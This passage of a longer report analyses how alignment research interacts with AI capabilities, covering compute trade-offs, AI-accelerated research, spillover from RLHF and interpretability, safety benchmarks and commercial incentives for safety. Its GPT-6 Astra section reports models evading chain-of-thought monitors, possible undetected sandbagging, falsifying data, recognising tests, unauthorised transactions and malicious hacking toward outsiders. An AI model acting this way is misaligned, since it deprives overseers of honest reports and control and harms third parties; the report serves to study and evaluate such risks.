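A lab could also take compute for more safety research from its customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers during a period of very fast progress. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capabilities research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. The loss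 is smaller with compute from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after that period ends. Otherwise, it is smaller with compute from capabilities research.

In Gan's main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the extra safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan assumes both the starting chances and the rate at which compute turns into safety, so these results depend on safety research working about as well as Gan supposes.

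The same function changes the estimated effect of withdrawal. In the invented example, worried researchers each hold back a quarter of their work, which cuts alignment labour by 20% and capabilities labour by 1.25%. If each field keeps its compute, alignment output falls by 11.5% and capabilities output by 0.7%. Output falls less than labour in both fields, but alignment still loses about 17 times as large a share of its output as capabilities does. With a labour exponent of 0.75 for alignment, its output falls by 15.4%, which is 22 times as large a share. If the lab passes the unused compute to its capabilities teams, alignment output falls by the full 20%.

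### How much AI speeds up capabilities research

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version of the assessment.

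One basis for the estimate is an index that combines scores on many tests of ability. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times.

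Some of Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded this as very weak evidence. As a rough check, if every researcher were 12 times as productive, a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of 0.55 would make overall progress 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's range. Redwood's lower exponent gives 2.9, just inside it. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate only if the exponent is low and the true figure is near the top of METR's range.

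METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* describes as tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR allowed that progress on messier tasks might not have sped up as much. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

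### Whether alignment gets the same help

METR measured how fast models become more capable, but no comparable index exists for alignment. The evidence on alignment comes from particular tasks and is good where someone can score the result.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models whose weights anyone can download. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents that designed and ran their own tests recovered nearly all of the performance gap in a safety research problem, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring, as GRC Report's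 *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* points out.

This is real alignment research that people used to do by hand. But the agents had a score to improve and worked on models small enough to test repeatedly. Much of alignment research has no such score. No existing score shows whether a method that makes a small model more honest will still work on a system that can tell when it is being tested, so someone has to decide.

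Judging which ideas deserve attention is one part of this harder work, and AI models have done badly at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

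Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly below 50% on a test this size could be bad luck, so it doesn't show that models are getting worse. But these models are far stronger by most other measures, and they should have improved on this test if good judgement about safety research came with general ability.

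The test is limited because experts agree with one another only some of the time, and a proposal they like may still fail. A model that is poor at ranking proposals could also be good at trying out all of them, which would make ranking less important where trials take few resources, but nobody can run trials of proposals about systems that don't exist yet.

Capabilities research needs judgement too, and METR's finding that AI can't make the most important contributions alone suggests that the need for judgement holds back both fields. But researchers can score more of the work in capabilities than in alignment. A capabilities researcher can usually find out within days or weeks whether a change made a model better at programming. An alignment researcher can find out as quickly whether a model flatters its users less, but not whether a much stronger model would hide its intentions.

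Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much this could matter. Suppose AI makes scorable work five times as fast and doesn't speed up other work, and that 80% of capabilities work is scorable but only 40% of alignment work is. Capabilities work that used to take 100 days would take 36 (20 for the unscorable part and 16 for the scorable part), making it 2.8 times as fast. Alignment work that used to take 100 days would take 68, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Capabilities research would then have sped up by 1.9 times as large a factor as alignment research, with no change in headcount in either field.

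Alignment research relies more on people, which could offset some of this. If its labour exponent is 0.75, making researchers 3.5 times as productive would speed it up by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2 for capabilities research. But this assumes that AI raises productivity equally in both fields, and the TASTE results cast doubt on that. On present evidence, AI probably speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research as a whole, but about as much as the measurable part of alignment research.

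The alignment work that still needs people is then increasingly choosing problems and judging whether a solution would hold up. When an experienced researcher withdraws, some of that judgement is lost, and a lab can't replace it by running more agents.

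## Measuring how far alignment work advances capabilities

Some alignment research also makes AI systems more capable, which effort ratios don't account for. The spillover weight, k, expresses the size of this effect.

To estimate k, pick an alignment result, find out which capabilities researchers used it, and work out how much effort it saved them. Then ask how soon someone else would have found it, because the alignment researchers caused only the head start:

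k = (capabilities effort saved per year × years of head start) ÷ alignment effort spent

Suppose ten alignment researchers spend two years (20 researcher-years) on a training technique that helps capabilities as much as 100 extra researchers would. If others would have found it six months later, the spillover is 50 researcher-years and k is 2.5. If they would have found it one month later, k is about 0.4.

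Citations and acknowledgements show who used a result. Researchers can only guess how much sooner capabilities advanced because of it, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. Famous cases also mislead, because people forget the alignment projects that no capabilities researcher used.

### How RLHF turned text predictors into products

After its first round of training, a language model predicts text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To get answers instead, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good answers written by people.

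RLHF goes further. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. A common formula links scores to preferences:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model over many rounds to write higher-scoring answers. People judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest.

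Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and he saw it as alignment research. He wanted to train AI on people's judgements of its actions, and then to tackle the cases that people can't judge. Colleagues later used the method in products, including ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

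Christiano defended work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious alignment methods use the same components. He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable models already were, making later progress more abrupt.

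His main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano thought RLHF mattered much less than OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to talk directly with users and to release it in a form that many more people could easily try. He also thought people hadn't appreciated the progress since GPT-3.

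OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so comparing them partly tests how much RLHF improves capabilities. Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF brought a real but modest improvement, whereas one user found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may also have had different training data, so RLHF may not explain all of the difference between them.

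How soon others would have done it is just as disputed. The critic pointed out that Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. But Schulman also cared about safety, as the critic noted, so what he would have done is weak evidence of what people without that motive would have done.

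Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did nothing for alignment either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, which is true for both alignment and capabilities. If his work brought RLHF forward only slightly, it did little to advance capabilities, but it also gained little time for the alignment problems that come next.

Christiano eventually estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to eight to 16 weeks. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano didn't give a share, but a tenth seems a fair reading of his view.

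To calculate k from these estimates, suppose that 5,000 researchers worked on capabilities and that developing RLHF took 50 researcher-years. One week of the field's work is then about 96 researcher-years. A one-week effect with a tenth of the credit gives a k of about 0.2, and a 16-week effect with half the credit gives about 15. The assumed field size and effort could both be badly off, but even with those fixed, the disagreement over effect and credit changes k by a factor of 80.

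Christiano also guessed that his own work in those years, including some early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by only a few days. If 1,000 researchers were driving progress, each contributed 0.1% on average, so a speed-up of 0.3% gives him a k of about 3, though few alignment researchers have had that much influence.

### Interpretability and the design of new models

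A trained model contains billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out what its parts do, which might one day let them check whether it has hidden goals.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studies components that search the preceding text for an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever came after it. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, they predict "Lovelace" after a second "Ada". Researchers at Redwood Research tested this account in small models by replacing the component's attention pattern with a simple matching rule. This recovered about 65% of the performance that would be lost by removing the component. Extending the rule to match longer sequences recovered another 10%.

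This finding helped shape a new kind of language model. In a standard model, attention compares every word with the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models carry forward a running summary instead, which takes less computation for long texts, but they predicted text less well. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced a better state space model, called H3. Its designers used a test called associative recall, in which a model is given pairs such as "a 1, b 2, c 3" followed by "b" and should answer "2". Drawing on the induction-heads work, they sketched how attention could solve the test and built a layer that could solve it too.

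H3 came within 0.4 points of a standard model on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the standard model by 1.0 point. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) credits associative recall with guiding H3's design and uses similar tests to develop another architecture, Hyena. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) still uses such tests to compare attention with Hyena and a newer design, Mamba.

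The link from interpretability to H3 is well documented, but how much interpretability sped up H3's development is not. Designers could have seen that state space models failed the recall test without knowing how attention passes it. One researcher who followed the case said in 2023 that, as far as they knew, no advance of this kind had contributed to the leading models.

To estimate k roughly, suppose 100 people worked on such architectures and interpretability research had taken 200 researcher-years by then. If the finding saved each of them three months, it saved 25 researcher-years in total, so k is 25 ÷ 200, or about 0.13. If it saved each of them a week, k is about 0.01, and if it saved each of them a year, k is 0.5.

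Besides H3, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that its inventors used to build a better classifier. Potts is enthusiastic about the field, yet he wrote that it had not come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in finding or fixing the problem.

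Up to 2025, interpretability had clearer successes in capabilities than in safety. Nate Soares, who supports the research, had warned in 2023 that this imbalance could get worse. He guessed that researchers were not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, but he expected them to stumble on some before learning enough about models to make them safe, so he wanted some of the work kept private.

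One participant in the same debate thought any general finding would help capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities research has more researchers and easier problems. Another replied that an easy problem usually has many solutions already, so one more adds little, while a single workable method could transform progress on a hard problem. Both effects are plausible. The first participant proposed studying the parts of a model that bear on its values, since those findings would have fewer uses in capabilities research.

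Interpretability researchers have since begun to work more directly on training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses signals from inside a model to reward it for making factually correct claims, which should make it more honest and more useful. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to guide training more generally. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) includes performance and safety among the improvements the field should aim for. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes only "initial success" in using interpretability findings to improve reinforcement learning. The k of interpretability is probably rising from a low level.

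### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, may offer a faster measure than tracing one result at a time. But if more capable models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a developer can train a larger model and call the higher score progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far safety benchmarks allowed this.

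They gave each model a capabilities score by combining its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination along which models differ most. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in test results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. In the table, 100% means identical rankings, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

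| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
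| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four behave like capabilities tests. The choice of metric also matters. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

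Newer models show a similar mixture. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly linked to capabilities than to one another, although the link to capabilities was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they avoid refusing harmless ones, measured something more distinct. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

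Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, seemed to measure reasoning more than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning raises the score even if the bias remains.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) studied models acting as agents. Across about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more factual and scientific knowledge completed more tasks (correlation +0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The negative correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models, so the apparent trade-off may be mostly chance. Knowledge had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks in the original group (+0.08) and a moderate one in the larger group (+0.34).

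They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge, a test of spotting dangerous behaviour. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some extent. A high score on R-Judge doesn't necessarily reflect safety or capability.

These correlations show whether more capable models get higher or lower safety scores, but k depends on whether safety work makes models more capable, so none of them is an estimate of k. More capable models probably write better poetry, but training a model on poetry won't necessarily improve its mathematics. A high correlation is a reason to check whether a project labelled "safety" is really improving general ability.

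Low and negative correlations are more informative because they identify problems that scaling alone won't fix. Training aimed at such problems can work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training specifically for safety reduced agents' vulnerabilities much more than general gains in capability would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a stronger model can be less safe because it can do more harm. For example, GPT-5 might help someone design a weapon when GPT-2 couldn't.

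### Is alignment research just capabilities research?

Some people think that alignment and capabilities research can't be separated. They argue that being able to steer a powerful AI is itself a powerful ability, and that a researcher who learned how to keep an AI's goals stable while it improved itself would also learn something about self-improvement. Ren and colleagues set out the related argument that training a model to satisfy people's preferences makes it more competent, because people prefer competent assistants. That is largely right for RLHF. It is less convincing for sycophancy, which got worse in more capable models, so reducing it has to take something other than general competence.

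At the other extreme, some think alignment research contributes almost nothing to capabilities. They argue that AI advances through more chips, more data and more efficient algorithms, and that alignment research supplies none of these. This is fairly accurate for much of the field, but alignment work that makes models easier to use also advances capabilities indirectly, by attracting customers and investors whose money pays for chips.

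Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure alignment researchers' share of total capabilities progress or how much each of them contributes. If R is 23 and k is 1, each alignment researcher advances capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher does. Together, alignment researchers then produce one unit of capabilities progress for every 23 that capabilities researchers produce, or about 4% of the total, which someone could call negligible. Christiano's expectation that spillover is a small part of total progress is therefore compatible with a high k.

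### What alignment gets from more capable models

Capabilities progress also helps alignment work. Christiano had expected two alignment methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. One was debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges, and the other was splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check. He later said he was off by a factor of about 100. Much of the work that followed RLHF also seemed to work only on models after GPT-3. He thought the best argument against his early work was that alignment researchers could have waited for better models and meanwhile studied methods that suited small ones.

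Interpretability may also benefit from larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained models to use concepts that people can understand. Larger models kept those concepts more distinct and used them in ways closer to their human meanings. The requirement reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant as computing power grew a thousandfold. Stronger models also make better research assistants, as the agents that reduced ten alignment failures at Anthropic showed.

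The spillover weight k counts only what capabilities research gains from alignment work. A high k therefore overstates the harm when the new capability also helps alignment researchers.

### A range for each kind of work

The RLHF calculation gave a k of 0.2 to 15, but RLHF was unusually successful. If one in five similar methods catches on and the others have no effect on capabilities, the average is 0.04 to 3. The range for interpretability comes from the H3 example. The last two rows of the table are judgements not based on a worked case.

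| Type of alignment work | Plausible k | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and preferences | 0.04 to 3 on average, up to 15 for a major success | One famous case, with disputed effects |
| Interpretability | 0.01 to 0.5 | A well-documented influence on H3, with a guessed head start |
| Reducing specific failures, such as sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks | 0 to 0.3 | Weak or negative correlations with capability, which bear on k only indirectly |
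| Theory about systems that don't exist yet | 0 to 0.1 | No documented spillover in the cases above, though theory can take decades to find a use |

These ranges are weak evidence, and any of them could miss the true value. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers, since work that makes today's models more useful has an obvious route into products and theory usually doesn't. A single figure for the whole field would mostly reflect how much RLHF-like work was counted. Labs could narrow the ranges by recording which alignment results their training teams use and estimating how long a substitute would have taken to develop.

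## Finding out which safety work customers pay for

Customers don't want to buy an AI system that ignores instructions, so a company that sells one has a commercial reason to fix it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, accept that alignment makes systems more useful and that companies already have strong incentives to work on it. They warn that public money spent on this work might only replace what companies would have spent anyway.

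*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* argues that market forces and regulation will shape AI's values more than developers' own values will, because companies that don't give customers what they want lose to companies that do. But this argument assumes somebody has already solved the technical problems of alignment, so it can't show that customers will pay for the solution.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does make that stronger claim in *Want to win the AGI race*. He doubts that society would let a company release a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so a lab might be unable to sell a system it couldn't align. He argues that alignment would be enormously valuable commercially even if this happened in only half of possible futures. One commenter replied that customers reward systems that appear to do what they want, but such systems may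 not keep doing it as they become more powerful. Another pointed out that Aschenbrenner was relying on governments and the press as well as customers, but all three can react only to dangers they know about.

### Three questions about a failure

Customers will pay to prevent some failures but not others. To tell which, it helps to ask whether the buyer sees the failure, whether the buyer bears the harm, and whether the failure happens before the buyer decides whether to buy. If all three are true, a company that doesn't address the problem loses sales.

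| Failure | Does the buyer see it? | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Does it happen before the buyer decides? | Commercial reason to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | Yes | Yes | Usually, in a trial | Strong |
| Leaked data | Sometimes, often late | Partly | Rarely | Fairly strong, because buyers fear it |
| Harm to third parties | Sometimes | Mostly not | Rarely | Weak without outside pressure |
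| Deception that nobody detects | No | Possibly | It may, but the buyer can't tell | Very weak |

Trials reveal only common failures, because a buyer needs about 3 ÷ p tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a share p of tasks. That is about 36 tasks for a failure that occurs 8% of the time, but about 3,000 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. A seller can still lose a renewal over failures that appear after the trial, so the third question matters less where customers can switch easily.

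Buyers will pay to avoid a harm they haven't yet seen, such as a data leak. A company knows what it would lose if its customer records got out, and it can ask a supplier for test results or security certificates. The people in those records would also suffer, but they don't choose the supplier.

A customer may want a model to do something that harms other people. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester played an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. It followed its user's instructions very well, though OpenAI never meant to release that version.

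Partial progress on alignment can even make things worse. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose that releasing a system earns $100 million, and that an accident would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $1.8 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of an accident is below 50%, but when everyone's losses are counted, the release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 5%. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 60% to 20% would therefore lead the developer to release a system that costs society a net $300 million on average. Lawsuits could make the developer pay for some of the losses to others.

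Undetected deception does worst on the test. If a model does a poor job on purpose and reports that it did its best, the buyer sees only a mediocre result. Buyers might still pay for protection, as people buy smoke alarms before they have a fire. But it is easy to check that a smoke alarm works, and nobody yet has an equally good way to check whether a model is deceptive.

A developer may invest too little in safety even when its customers see and bear the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend less than the profit-maximising amount, because its safety work benefits all its customers and it has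 to bargain with each for a share of the gain.

The shortfall can be large. In Tsoy's model, when customers pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the provider collects φ^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ)) times as many safety-training examples as would be best for the industry. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its examples transfer to customers' tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider collects a quarter of the best amount. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the businesses using the AI bear the costs of accidents.

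These differences affect whether work still gets done when a worried researcher turns it down. A company has less reason to replace someone who turns down work on detecting deception than someone who turns down work on instruction-following, because fewer sales depend on detecting deception.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the world's most intelligent and aligned model. The press reported that it misbehaved much less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, confirms both.

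The first result comes from a test of computer use in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe way to finish. Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised transaction, 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra. For unauthorised transactions alone, the rate fell from 38.0% with Sol to 6.8% with Astra.

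Customers would notice a smaller change than that, because OpenAI by default gives its models a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, Sol's failure rate was 8.0% and Astra's was 3.0%. Giving Sol the policy therefore removed more failures than replacing Sol with Astra did afterwards. The policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred at a rate of 4.5% with it and 4.3% without it.

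OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a fall from 22.0% to 2.4% on a computer-use safety benchmark. This separate measurement used a generic set-up that also allowed comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%. OpenAI evidently expected this kind of safety to help sell the model, since it published the figures alongside the coding scores.

The second result concerns the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI uses other AI models to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it reports a "substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works. In one test, researchers told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. A model that can control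 its reasoning may also be able to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it.

The announcement tells customers that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but attributes the finding to tests in which the model was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. According to the system card, monitors that read only the reasoning also did worse in tests without that request, mostly because Astra wrote less. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

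A customer would notice the first change, because a business pays when its AI agent buys the wrong thing. The customer probably wouldn't notice the second, because an agent that has become harder to monitor still does the same work, and the business learns of the problem only if someone reads the documentation. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra covertly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

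Poor monitoring also makes some of the good results less convincing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card* argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The workplace figures are harder to dismiss because they count what the model did, but they cover only the kinds of mistake included in the test.

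The system card also covers harm to outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra acted maliciously toward outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500, but a customer who cares only about finishing the exercise has little reason to add that instruction. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might act differently in a real one.

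OpenAI works on monitorability and has said it won't accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. This may be partly because it uses its own models to write code and would be harmed if they sabotaged its systems. But it released Astra with the problem unsolved, and neither customers nor governments stopped it. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction, though he was writing about much more dangerous systems. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the month after the release. According to Zvi, a blogger who follows the labs closely, Robinson wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices "when we aren't looking".

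### The alignment tax

Some alignment work pays for itself, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did when it made chatbots easier to use. Other work carries an "alignment tax", meaning an extra cost, delay or loss of performance. With Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever models used by outside customers call tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned customers that the extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Customers will notice those interruptions, but not most of the harm the monitoring prevents.

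Competition can lead companies to avoid this tax even when they would all be better off paying it. Suppose two companies each expect a profit of $100 million, and a precaution costs $20 million. If only one company skips the precaution, it launches earlier and takes $40 million of profit from the other. Each company that skips it also makes a scandal more likely, which costs both companies $30 million on average. The table shows one company's profit in millions of dollars.

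| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes the precaution | 80 | 10 |
| Company skips it | 110 | 40 |

Each company makes $30 million more by skipping the precaution, whatever its rival does. If both skip it, each makes $40 million instead of the $80 million it would have made if both had taken it.

Customers can change this outcome if they notice that a company has skipped the precaution. Suppose skipping it also costs a company $35 million in lost business from customers who wanted it. Skipping now leaves the company $5 million worse off, so both companies take the precaution. That could happen with a precaution against unwanted purchases. Few customers would leave over a missing precaution against undetected deception, so both companies would still skip that one.

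*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a fuller version of this race. A company advances 1.0 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it doesn't, which comes to 9 or 13.5 steps over the expected nine rounds. A company that develops unsafely risks losing everything it has won, but its rival doesn't share that loss. Because the company bears all of the risk itself, it has more reason to be careful than either company in the example above.

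*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the harm a company imposes on others from the advantage it gains by beating them. In the two-company example, the harm is the $30 million that the scandal costs the rival, and the advantage is the $40 million that moves from one company to the other. The paper also summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which companies race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Companies find it harder to keep holding back when they can hide what their systems can do, because neither can check that the other is keeping to the slower pace.

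### Shorter tests

Labs seem to have cut safety testing under competitive pressure. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models, and links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. Better automated tests could explain part of the reduction, but one tester called the cut reckless.

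The same month, OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and later admitted this was the wrong call. CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, who described pressure to put products ahead of research and safety checks. It also noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 lacked its usual safety documentation for weeks after release. Most of this evidence is testimony, some of it from unnamed or former employees, but the accounts cover several companies and are consistent with one another.

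Outside testers can be short of time too. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for only two of them.

### What business customers choose

The best evidence on demand is Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a survey of 3,003 American managers in July 2026. Among managers at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% rated accuracy and quality very important in choosing an AI platform, 75% rated security, privacy and data handling very important, and 73% rated legal and compliance requirements very important. Only 52% gave total cost that rating.

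Managers can call something "very important" without acting on it, so their reasons for actual changes are more informative. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI arrangements in the past year, 48% gave security or data handling as a major reason, compared with 49% for quality and 22% for lower cost. These managers care about failures that would hurt their own companies. The published results include nothing about harm to outsiders or undetected deception.

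An earlier survey of large companies by the investment firm a16z suggests the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that more than a third preferred closed models, and that data security was one reason. Anthropic was gaining customers, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* quotes an engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks saying that Anthropic prioritised safety and security "a lot more" than others. One customer's opinion doesn't show that safety caused the growth, and a security company is likely to care about safety more than most.

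Sellers seem less interested in safety than buyers are. In *AI Vendor Race*, a report for the research firm Gartner, Lee (2026) found that technology chief executives ranked AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee argues that they are missing an opportunity, because better safeguards would remove buyers' doubts and speed up sales.

### Companies that sell safety

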